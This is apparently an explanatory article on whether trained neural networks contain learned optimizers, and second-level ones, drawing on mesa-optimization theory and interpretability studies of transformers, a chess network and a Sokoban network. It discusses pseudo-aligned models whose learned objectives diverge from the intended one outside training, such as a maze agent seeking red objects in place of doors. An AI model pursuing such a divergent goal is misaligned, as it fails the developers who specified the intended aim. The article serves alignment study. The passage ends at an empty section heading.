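# Whether mesa-mesa-optimizers are likely to arise inside trained neural networks

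## What is a mesa-optimizer, and what would a second one inside it be?

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that runs its own optimization process, searching among candidates for ones that score well on some criterion. The training process that produced the model is also an optimizer, so there are already two. A mesa-mesa-optimizer would be a third, produced by the model's own search while the model is running. The question matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because each optimizer has its own criterion, and the third one's may differ greatly from the one the developers wrote down.

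### Training a network and running it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. Developers do not set the weights by hand. They choose a loss function J, which measures how badly the network does on example data, and leave an algorithm, usually gradient descent, to lower it. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the procedure to finding low ground in the dark with a ball: let it roll a little, stop it, let it roll again. In symbols, every weight θᵢ takes a small step against the slope of the loss,

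θᵢ → θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

where ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The steps repeat until the slopes are almost zero. Gradient descent reaches a local low point this way, which may or may not be the lowest one.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the period of use that follows is called run time. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. During the pass, the network computes intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the input. Anything new that the network produces at run time must therefore be in its activations or its output.

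Most current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions in the input, and another operation then transforms the information at each position. Each layer works on the output of the layer below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass. A computation's serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

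A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, the network predicts the next token. The software then adds a token to the text and runs the network again. A model can also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Because the model reads this text back, later passes can use results from earlier ones.

### The 2019 definition

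*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the vocabulary of mesa-optimization. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. The definition concerns internal structure, so good results alone do not satisfy it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, gradient descent optimizes an image classifier for accuracy, but the classifier generally does not optimize anything itself. A planning algorithm that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and picks the best one is an optimizer, and so is gradient descent, which searches through settings of the weights.

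The base optimizer is the training algorithm, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to choose between possible models. If the trained model is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta" and refers to a process one layer below instead of one layer above. Earlier writers called mesa-optimizers "inner optimizers" or "optimization daemons", according to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research.

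Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective rewards reaching a door. A mesa-objective of reaching something red would earn the same reward throughout training, and the difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object. They call such a model pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective on past data but departs from it elsewhere.

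"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimizer as a neural network that implements an optimization process, not as a "subagent" that has emerged somewhere within the network, so describing a second optimizer as "inside" the first can mislead. The paper also generally assumes that the base optimizer is a mechanical procedure, such as gradient descent, rather than an intelligent agent that chooses to create a helper. That assumption is less secure at a second level, because the system producing the new optimizer is a trained model, which may be a capable one.

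Other writers find the definition too narrow. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into selection, in which a process can try out many candidates and compare them, and control, in which a system steers along the one path it actually takes, as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile does. The 2019 definition covers only selection. It leaves out plants, which achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings with no target stored anywhere. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* raises the case of humans, who are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, with evolution as the base optimizer. Most human optimization is implicit, so humans would seem to fail the test. In the comments on that post, a co-author of the 2019 paper was willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but he wanted to keep the claim that a trained system's goals are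 in general distinct from the criterion that selected it.

A looser definition is reasonable if the worry is about goals in general, but the narrow one is more useful for counting levels. An investigator can look for a search with candidates and a stored criterion in a network, and can sensibly ask which process put it there. Under a looser definition, almost any part of a network that adapts to its input could count as a further level, and the question of how likely a second one is would have little meaning.

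### The numbered levels and the maze

A second-level optimizer, or mesa-mesa-optimizer, is an optimizer that a mesa-optimizer's search produces and that has its own criterion. This criterion may match the mesa-objective perfectly, but it still belongs to the new optimizer because the new search uses it directly, without referring back to the mesa-objective.

The forum post *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* describes the idea as a series of numbered levels, which it compares to a Babushka doll. It applies these levels to a maze whose exit was always at position (10, 10) during training.

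| Level | Optimizer | Criterion | Criterion in the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gradient descent | Base objective | Reach the exit |
| 1 | The trained network | Mesa-objective | Reach position (10, 10) |
| 2 | An optimizer that the network creates at run time | The new optimizer's own objective | Maximize distance from the origin |

The post describes an alignment problem at each level. At level 0, the base objective has to match what humans value. At level 1, the mesa-objective has to match the base objective, which is the usual inner alignment problem. At level 2, the new optimizer's objective has to match the mesa-objective.

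The lower two criteria can agree on the best position and still rank other positions differently. For an agent at position (x, y), the mesa-objective is to minimize √((x − 10)² + (y − 10)²), while the level 2 criterion is to maximize √(x² + y²). If the coordinates run from 0 to 10, the point farthest from the origin is (10, 10), so a complete search ends there under either criterion. But position (7, 7) is about 4.2 units from (10, 10) and position (10, 4) is 6 units from it, so (7, 7) is better by the mesa-objective. Their distances from the origin are about 9.9 and 10.8, so (10, 4) is better by the level 2 criterion. A search that used the level 2 criterion and had to stop early would therefore go wrong even in the familiar maze. In a larger maze, with coordinates up to 20, even a complete search would go wrong, because it would head for (20, 20). If someone then moved the exit to (3, 15),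 neither criterion would lead to it.

In a note added in 2023, the post's author called it "pretty confused and confusing", chiefly because avoiding mesa-optimizers, which the post had recommended, no longer seemed a coherent aim. The numbering does not depend on that recommendation, but it has a separate gap. The maze story has the network "implement" a new route-finding algorithm at run time, which could mean either that the network devised the algorithm on the spot or that training had stored it in the weights and the network merely ran it. One learned optimizer has produced another only if the network devised the algorithm itself.

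### Four things that get called a second level

Discussions of nested optimizers run together at least four different arrangements, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

One is recursive search, in which a search calls itself on smaller versions of its problem. A chess program, for example, values a move by the best reply to it, values that reply by the best answer to it, and so on down the tree. When a criterion takes too much computation to evaluate directly, Demski notes, such a search copes "by recursively searching for good moves in subgames". A single procedure carries out all these searches using a single criterion, winning the game, with the sign reversed for the opponent's turns. A maze solver may also give its sub-searches temporary targets, such as reaching a gate at (5, 5) before heading on to (10, 10), but it is still calling the same procedure, and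 each target disappears when the call returns. Searches nest naturally in this way, so finding a search within a search in some network would not be enough to establish that it contains a mesa-mesa-optimizer.

In another case, gradient descent has written two searches with separate criteria into the weights. One might look for routes while the other looks for the likeliest location of a hidden exit. One might also serve the other. Demski points out that a good search algorithm has to choose which candidate to evaluate next, and that it can do this by building a model of where good candidates lie and searching the model. He gives estimation-of-distribution algorithms as an example. If training produced both searches, both are at level 1 because the base optimizer created them, even if one runs inside the other. Their criteria can still conflict with each other and with the base objective,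 which is reason enough to care about them. But training has had the chance to correct each search across many examples, and each leaves a lasting trace in the weights.

In the strict case, a mesa-optimizer whose weights are fixed finds or builds another optimizer during its own search and then uses it. This run-time optimizer exists in the activations, or perhaps in a chain of thought that spells out a procedure for the network to follow. Only this case repeats, one level down, the original step in which gradient descent searched a space of models, selected one for its performance, and got an optimizer whose criterion nobody had specified. The run-time optimizer may also differ from one input to the next. Inspecting the weights could reveal the process that generates run-time optimizers without revealing the criterion of any particular one. The base optimizer never adjusts that criterion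 directly, since it adjusts only the weights of the network that produces the run-time optimizer.

The fourth kind is the external optimizer, a program or agent that the model creates outside itself. A language model with access to a computer might write a route-finding program and run it, or train a separate neural network. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* counts this as level 2 and gives a parallel example from evolution, in which natural selection produces humans, and a human who wants a successful paperclip factory builds an AI that maximizes paperclips. Of the four kinds, this one may well matter most in practice, because an external optimizer can persist after the model has stopped running and can have far more computing power than a forward pass. The post considers this route the most likely. But an external optimizer is little evidence about what arises inside trained networks,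 and developers can inspect it in ordinary ways that don't work for activations, such as logging the code a model writes and the programs it launches.

When a model works in text, a run-time optimizer can be hard to distinguish from an external one. A workable test is what executes the procedure. The optimizer is part of the model's own run if the model writes down a search method and then carries it out itself, token by token, but it is external if the model passes the same text to a separate computer program.

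### Planners and learners

In the strict case, the mesa-optimizer's own search must produce the second optimizer. A search returns one of its candidates, so this can happen only if some of the candidates are optimizers, and in many searches none are.

A planner is an optimizer that searches over actions or plans, such as "turn left" or a list of forty moves. A list of moves can't be an optimizer, however powerful the search that found it, because it doesn't select among candidates by any criterion. A learner is an optimizer that searches over policies, models or algorithms, which take inputs and compute outputs and can themselves be optimizers. Gradient descent is a learner, which is why mesa-optimizers are possible.

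The 2019 definitions by Hubinger and colleagues already contain this asymmetry. They define the base objective as the criterion for choosing "between different possible systems" and the mesa-objective as the criterion for choosing "between different possible outputs". Their general definition of an optimizer also lets it choose among policies, so a mesa-optimizer can be a learner. But they mostly describe mesa-optimizers that choose outputs, and a chain of optimizers ends at a planner of that kind because it doesn't select another optimizer.

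Two maze-solving networks illustrate the difference. The first receives a map and returns a path, as in an example from Hubinger and colleagues. It generates possible routes, checks each against its criterion of reaching (10, 10) in few steps, and outputs the best. If it works like this, it is a mesa-optimizer with no second one inside it. Even if it calls its search recursively on parts of the map, the search still outputs a route rather than another optimizer.

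The other network is a learner. It receives a record of earlier wandering in an unfamiliar maze and, at run time, fits a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a move to every position. It tries different policies against the record, scores them by how quickly they would lead to (10, 10), and acts on the best. Whether a second-level optimizer results depends on which policy it selects. The policy might be a plain table with an entry for each position, such as "at (3, 4), go up", which involves no search. Or it might be a rule that looks five moves ahead from the agent's current position, compares the positions it could reach by their distance from the origin, and steps towards the farthest. Because that rule selects among candidates by a criterion, it would be a mesa-mesa-optimizer, and its criterion would be the one at level 2 of the post's maze.

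A real network comes part of the way towards this second design. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on a large family of navigation tasks. For each task, the network received a record of exploratory moves and a current position, and learned to predict the best next move. They then fixed the weights and tested the network in environments whose states it had never encountered. In a five-by-five grid, it performed almost as well as possible after the record had included the reward just once. In more than 60% of test runs, it took a shortcut that was not in the record, compared with 2% for a random policy. In-context learning is this kind of improvement from examples in the input, with no change to the weights.

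Fang and Rajan describe an outer loop, which trains the weights, and an inner loop, which is the learning algorithm that results. They found that the network stored intermediate results at the positions of earlier tokens and retrieved them when it had to choose a move, rather than following the standard methods of reinforcement learning. The network learns in the loose sense that it constructs a policy for a new maze, but there is no sign that it searches through policies by comparing them against a criterion it represents. The resulting policy gives a move for a position, which a network can do without search.

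Some cases also fall between planners and learners. A plan can contain conditions ("if the corridor is blocked, go back to the last junction"), and a plan with enough conditions is a policy. A plan can also include writing a search program. The planner's output is still only a series of actions, but those actions create an optimizer outside the network. For a further optimizer to arise within the network's own computation, the network needs a search whose candidates can themselves search.

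## Do trained networks contain even one learned optimizer?

Some trained networks do contain a learned optimizer, on a reasonable reading of the definition. Researchers have found a gradient-descent procedure inside small transformers trained on artificial sequences, and a route-planning procedure inside a small network that plays a box-pushing game. The evidence is suggestive but less complete for a strong chess network, and weaker still for language models. Any of these procedures could produce a second level only if what it selects can itself search.

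### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

In-context learning on sequences of vectors is the case with the most complete mathematics. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest version, each vector is a matrix W times the previous one, plus noise. They drew a new random W for every sequence, so a network had to infer W from the vectors it had already received and could not succeed by memorizing one matrix in its weights.

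A statistician would solve this problem by fitting a matrix Φ to the sequence so far. After t vectors, the natural measure of how badly Φ fits is the total squared error of its predictions,

Lₜ(Φ) = Σᵢ ½‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²,  with i running from 1 to t − 1.

The researchers hypothesized that the trained transformer does something equivalent during its forward pass. Under this hypothesis, Lₜ is the mesa-objective, and Φ is a set of fast parameters that exist only in the activations and change with every sequence. Φₜ is their value after t vectors.

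A single attention layer can carry out one step of this fitting. Starting from an initial guess Φ₀, a gradient step of size η gives

Φₜ = Φ₀ + η Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φ₀sᵢ)sᵢᵀ.

The network does not need this matrix itself, only the prediction it makes for the current vector sₜ. Multiplying both sides by sₜ gives

Φₜsₜ = Φ₀sₜ + η Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φ₀sᵢ)(sᵢᵀsₜ).

The last factor, sᵢᵀsₜ, is a number that measures how closely an earlier vector resembles the current one. So the correction is a sum of the old prediction errors at earlier positions, each weighted by this resemblance.

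An attention layer computes sums of this form. It derives a query from the current position, and a key and a value from each position it can attend to, and adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Standard attention first applies a function called softmax, which makes the match scores positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores. If the value is the prediction error, the key is the earlier vector and the query is the current vector, a linear attention layer outputs the gradient correction. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down network weights that achieve this, provided each token already holds the current vector, the previous vector and the initial prediction.

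For example, suppose the one-dimensional sequence is 1, 2, 4, so the hidden rule is doubling. With Φ₀ = 0, the errors are 2 and 4 and the earlier values are 1 and 2, so one step gives Φ = η(2·1 + 4·2) = 10η. If η = 0.2, then Φ = 2 and the layer correctly predicts 8, but if η = 0.1, then Φ = 1 and the layer predicts 4.

Training did produce this solution. When the researchers trained a single layer of linear attention on next-vector prediction, its weights took on the predicted pattern and its error converged to that of one gradient step with a well-chosen η and Φ₀. In deeper linear networks, they replaced the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and lost almost no accuracy. Standard transformers with softmax attention first learned to bind neighbouring vectors in one token, which builds the small training set that the fitting needs. Their later layers then behaved much like successive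 steps of a more elaborate fitting procedure. Simple classifiers read the coming vector from the activations more accurately at deeper layers, as expected if the layers were gradually lowering a loss.

Whether a single layer of this kind is an optimizer under the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads that definition. The layer moves down the gradient of a specific loss, but it takes only one step from a fixed starting point, and it never computes the value of Lₜ or writes out the new matrix. The deeper networks are better candidates because they improve a solution over several layers.

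The procedure clearly searches over matrices, each of which is a model of the sequence, so the transformer is a learner rather than a planner. A matrix can only multiply a vector, so none of these models could be a second optimizer.

### When training finds this solution, and when it does not

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that suitable weights exist and that training found them in their experiments. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked when training must find them. They analysed one layer of linear attention on noiseless sequences in which W is diagonal and preserves the size of every coordinate. They also assumed that the initial weights had a convenient diagonal pattern and that the training steps were infinitely small.

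Under these assumptions, what the layer learns depends on how the sequences begin. If the coordinates of the first vector are drawn independently from the same distribution, with mean zero and finite moments (such as a normal distribution centered at zero), the layer learns to perform exactly one gradient step on the squared error. Zheng and colleagues proved that training does not produce this step if every sequence begins with a vector of ones. Their simulations suggest that the layer then performs a modified step, which rescales and mixes the components of the gradient.

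They also proved that the layer can learn the gradient step and still predict badly. With normally distributed starting vectors and long sequences, its prediction is on average only a fifth of the true next value, because it uses the same step size for every sequence. In a long sequence, the layer's prediction for a coordinate is roughly the correct value times c·x², where x is the coordinate's starting value and c is the learned step size. The ideal c is 1/x², which differs between sequences. Minimizing the average squared error over all sequences, E[x²(1 − c·x²)²], gives c = E[x⁴]/E[x⁶]. For a normal distribution with variance σ² this is 3σ⁴/15σ⁶, or 1/(5σ²), so c·x² averages 1/5. The problem disappears if each starting vector has a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, because one step size then suits every sequence.

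This layer has a sensible mesa-objective, but its search is too weak to satisfy it. Poor performance therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks an internal optimizer.

These experiments don't establish that large language models learn in context by gradient descent. The sequences are far simpler than language, and von Oswald and colleagues call for more work outside their controlled setting. Zheng and colleagues list several rival explanations of in-context learning. For instance, a model might infer which familiar topic a text belongs to, or average over earlier examples and give more weight to similar ones.

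Researchers have found another mechanism, the induction head, in real language models. It looks up the earlier items that most resemble the current one and predicts whatever followed them. It doesn't fit a model or reduce a loss, so it is not an optimizer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that this lookup gets worse on their tasks as the vectors get longer, while least-squares fitting is barely affected, which could lead training to favor fitting on those tasks. Fitting has less of an advantage on text, where the same tokens and phrases recur and lookup can work well.

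### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The network was not trained for research on learned algorithms. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examines the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass.

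They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker network does not. Each has a single best line of play. They count every turn as a move, so the third move is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

To test this, they used activation patching, which involves running the network on two nearly identical positions and copying one activation from one run into the other. A large change in the output means the copied activation held something the output depends on. Patching the layer 10 activation for the square where the third move would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle cut the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

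Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Deleting a single number in that head, out of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict the third move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

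These results are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. They are weaker evidence of search, since Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as would happen if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move, but concluded that the methods could not distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

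A working look-ahead procedure does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the move the same network would have made if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the move decoded from an intermediate layer was correct but the final move was not. Many of the correct moves were sacrifices, which the network usually replaced with quieter moves. Jenner and colleagues' tests still showed look-ahead along the correct line in these positions.

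Sandmann and colleagues traced the failures to a preference for safe play that grows in the late layers. When they pushed the activations against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. They also ran the search that generates the network's training targets on these positions. It put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the base objective did not favor the override. Someone who worked out the look-ahead procedure and used it to predict the network's moves would have been wrong in thousands of positions.

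If the chess network is an optimizer, it is a planner, whose candidates are moves or lines of play.

### Route planning in Sokoban

Researchers have a much fuller account of a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The most studied Sokoban network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one moment to the next. It has three layers and runs them three times before each action. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, and gave it no explicit model of how the game works.

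In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call such a network a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Using probes, they could tell from the activations at each square whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait before acting.

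To test whether the network acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and added activations that marked the long route as the plan. When they did this at the last layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% for walking and 4.1% for pushing. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, consisting mostly of examples in which a route runs into an obstacle and the network replaces it with a better one.

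Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating where they lead and selecting the one with the highest value. They confirmed that their version of the network has a plan, which a probe could read up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. But they could not find a number in the activations that represented a plan's value, and the levels where extra thinking time helped most were not the ones that take a standard search algorithm a lot of work. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

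A year later, an overlapping team took the same network apart. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read much of the procedure directly from the weights:

- The network stores routes in particular channels, which are grids of activations with one value per square. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.
- Some weights start short stretches of route beside the boxes and targets. Others, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen each stretch a square at a time.
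- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels pass these back along the route and erase it from the blocked end, so another route can take its place.
- Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Interventions support this description. The researchers found 59 channels that hold routes and 37 that do not. Erasing what the route channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. When they cut the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They found the same main components in four more networks they trained separately.

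On this basis Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. So two papers from largely the same group reached opposite verdicts on one network. The later paper had new evidence, since it showed that routes compete and that a mechanism picks the winner. It also used a looser idea of value, in which the strength of a route's activations serves as a score but doesn't estimate the reward the route would earn.

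The difference shows in how the network treats long routes. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so a score that matched the training objective would be lower for a longer route. The route channels contain no such penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. This is a harmless example of a gap between a base objective and what a learned planner does.

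Networks trained to play Sokoban remain the best evidence for a learned planner. Researchers can observe both the candidate routes for a box and the competition between them, although which route wins depends partly on the timing of the process rather than on a criterion that the network represents. The winner is only a route, so it is not a further optimizer.

### Words chosen in advance

The clearest comparable result in a large language model comes from Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model had produced any of the second line, activations associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were present. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activation, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

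The model had two candidate words for the ending available at once, and the choice between them shaped the words that came before. This is planning in an ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that the model compared the endings by a criterion it represents, because a learned association between a sound and the words that rhyme with it could have supplied both. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this kind rely on effects measured in particular prompts, whereas an explanation read from the weights covers every input. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents optimize a goal internally at all.

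### What would a detection of a second level have to show?

None of these studies reports a second-level optimizer, and none was designed to look for one. Finding one search nested in another would not be enough to establish one. In the maze learner from the previous section, which fits a policy to a record of earlier wandering, an investigator would have to find alternative policies in the activations and show that the network selects among them by some score. The selected policy would also have to select among options itself, by a criterion such as distance from the origin.

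That inner criterion would also have to form at run time, so a different record of wandering should be able to produce a different criterion without any change to the weights. Editing the criterion in the activations should redirect the inner search without changing how the outer search scores policies. The inner search would also have to influence what the network does, and the chess results show that this can't be assumed.

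One likely false alarm is a search that takes its target as an input, which could be mistaken for a second optimizer. *Searching for Search*, a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that any general-purpose search must take its target this way. Even a network trained for one target may benefit, since it could break a problem into parts and run the same search on each. The inner target would then vary from one input to the next, and editing it would redirect the search. But if training stored the search procedure in the weights, this is recursive search with temporary targets, not a new optimizer. To rule out this false alarm, an investigator would have to trace where the inner procedure came from, which requires something like the weight-level account of the Sokoban network.

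A loose standard would also produce false alarms in very simple systems. Suppose someone records the points that gradient descent visits on a bowl-shaped function, ½xᵀAx, and gives them to a transformer of the kind von Oswald and colleagues studied. Each point equals the previous one multiplied by the matrix I − εA, where I is the identity matrix and ε is the step size. If the transformer fits this matrix in context, the fitted matrix acts as a set of fast parameters that perform gradient descent on the bowl. If every step down a slope counts as optimization, one optimizer has then produced another. A strict standard would exclude this case, because the fitted matrix contains no candidates and no criterion apart from the multiplication itself.

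It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a search that is there. *Searching for Search* points out that people disagree about what counts as search. Most would include the tree search in a chess engine, but they disagree about natural selection and even gradient descent. A learned search might not list possible solutions. Strong human chess players often look for threats they must answer, which rules out most moves without considering each one. A network could search over similar constraints, or over some compressed description that no investigator would recognize.

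Finding no candidates with a probe rules out only those in the format the probe was built to read. Probes can also mislead when they succeed, because they may have detected something that merely correlates with the feature of interest. In the post's example, a probe for "king safety" in a chess network might really be detecting the number of pieces on the board. Interventions help with this second problem, though it is hard to change one feature without disturbing others.

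No one has reported a second-level optimizer in a trained network, but this is weak evidence that none exist. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters, and after several years of study by more than one group, 21 of its 96 channels still have no clear interpretation. An optimizer that a large language model builds for a single input would be far harder to find. The networks that researchers understand best are also poor places to look, because they only have to output the next vector in a sequence, a chess move or a route for a box, and they can do this without building something that searches.

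## Would the training pressures that favour one learned optimizer favour a second?

The same pressures would favour a second learned optimizer, but only under narrower conditions. The two main reasons to expect a first one are that varied tasks favour working out answers at run time and that a search can be a short description of a complicated policy. When applied to a second optimizer, both reasons mostly favour a single search that the network reuses on many subproblems. Training can store that search once, whereas the network would have to build a second optimizer at run time for every input. Building one is worthwhile only if a single run contains many varied subproblems that no stored method handles well.

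### A budget for optimization

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They suppose that a given level of performance always requires some minimum number of bits. Gradient descent can supply them during training by tuning the weights, or the trained network can supply them at run time by searching.

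Their toy model compares the two. Training applies P bits in total, in an environment with N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can apply x bits of its own search costs f(x) of those P bits. Training has to spread the rest over all N instances, but the network can direct its whole search at the one instance it faces. Each instance therefore receives

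(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimization, and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose P = 1,000,000, N = 10,000 and f(x) = 1,000x, and the network's limited computing power caps x at 200. Without search, each instance receives 1,000,000/10,000 = 100 bits. With x = 200, training uses 200,000 bits to produce the search and spreads the other 800,000 over the instances, giving each 80 bits. The network's search adds 200 bits to each instance, for a total of 280.

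With fewer instances, the result reverses. If N = 500, each instance receives 2,000 bits without search but only 1,600 + 200 = 1,800 with it. At this rate, each extra bit of search reduces the tuning of each instance by 1,000/N bits, so search helps only if N is above 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues contrast tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play, with chess and Go, where the best programs of the time searched during the game.

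The model assumes that each instance needs a completely distinct policy, but real instances usually share something, and it is often unclear what should count as one instance. It also assumes that f(x) doesn't exceed P and doesn't depend on N. The second condition is harder to defend. Hubinger and colleagues justify it by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment, though they accept that the independence isn't complete. Efficient search often exploits the structure of a particular problem, so a search tuned to one kind of problem may be little use on another. For example, checking whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is hard in general but easy if each condition involves at most two variables.

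### The same calculation one level down

Hubinger and colleagues don't apply their formula to a second level, but it is easy to extend. The extension and all its numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose a network can apply X bits of optimization during one run, or episode, and the episode contains M sub-instances that each need a different solution. Building an inner optimizer that applies y bits to each sub-instance costs g(y) of the X bits. Each sub-instance then receives

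(X − g(y))/M + y.

If g(y) = 1,000y, the same price as before, the inner optimizer pays only if M is above 1,000.

A second level never helps the network in the first example, which has X = 200. If its episode is a maze with four sections, so M = 4, each section receives 50 bits when the network works on it directly. If the network put its entire budget into an inner optimizer, y would be 0.2, and each section would receive a fifth of a bit.

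A much stronger network with a much more varied episode could pass the threshold. With X = 200,000 and M = 2,000, each sub-instance receives 100 bits directly. An inner optimizer with y = 100 would use 100,000 bits and leave 50 for each sub-instance, which would then have 150 in total. However, at 1,000 bits of training per bit of run-time search, this network would take 200 million bits to train, 200 times the training budget in the first example.

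All of this assumes that the network is a learner, so that its search can return an optimizer, and that training has taught it to divide its effort well. It also depends heavily on g(y), the number of bits an inner optimizer requires. If g(y) were only 2y, the weaker network could use its 200 bits to get an inner optimizer with y = 100, which would double what each of the four sections receives. Nobody has measured g(y) in a real network.

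The comparison also leaves out a third option, in which gradient descent stores the inner optimizer in the weights. Training would then use the 100,000 bits once, 0.05% of its 200 million, and the network would not have to use them again in every episode. Each sub-instance would receive 100 bits from the network's own budget and 100 from the stored inner optimizer, for a total of 200, which is more than the 150 it would receive if the network built the inner optimizer at run time.

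If one inner search suits every episode, storing it is better than building one at run time. This makes it hard to use the budget argument twice. The argument for the first level depends on search being general, because otherwise f(x) would grow with N. But if search is general, there is no benefit to building a new one at run time, since the network can give the stored one a new target. A run-time optimizer is useful only if different episodes call for different methods of search, and in that case the first-level argument is weaker too.

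### Variety in practice

Experiments support part of the budget argument. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on mixtures of tasks and varied how many tasks each mixture contained. In their simplest setting, each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The network receives a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next draw.

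A network can do this in two ways. It can store the training urns in its weights and work out which of them the draws probably came from, which is very accurate for those urns but useless for new ones. Or it can ignore the stored urns and estimate the proportions by counting the draws. As the number of training urns rose, the networks switched from memorizing to the general strategy. The same switch occurred in a regression task and a classification task.

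Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Their formula for the log odds that a network memorizes is

η = γ · n^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

where n is the number of training steps, ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the average loss, and ΔK is the extra penalty it incurs for complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. A longer list of urns is harder to compress, so more variety raises ΔK and favors the general strategy. With only three fitted numbers (γ, α and a third inside ΔK), the formula predicted the networks' outputs closely in all three settings.

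So variety does push training towards solutions that adapt at run time, but variety alone need not produce even one optimizer. The general strategy for urns is just a tally with a small constant added to each count, which involves no search.

With a moderate number of tasks, longer training brought memorizing back, because the accuracy term keeps growing as training continues while the complexity term stays fixed. The training time this took rose more than proportionally with the number of tasks, so the general strategy might last indefinitely on very varied data. Wider networks memorized more, and Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the penalty on complexity may be weaker in larger networks.

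### Search as a short description

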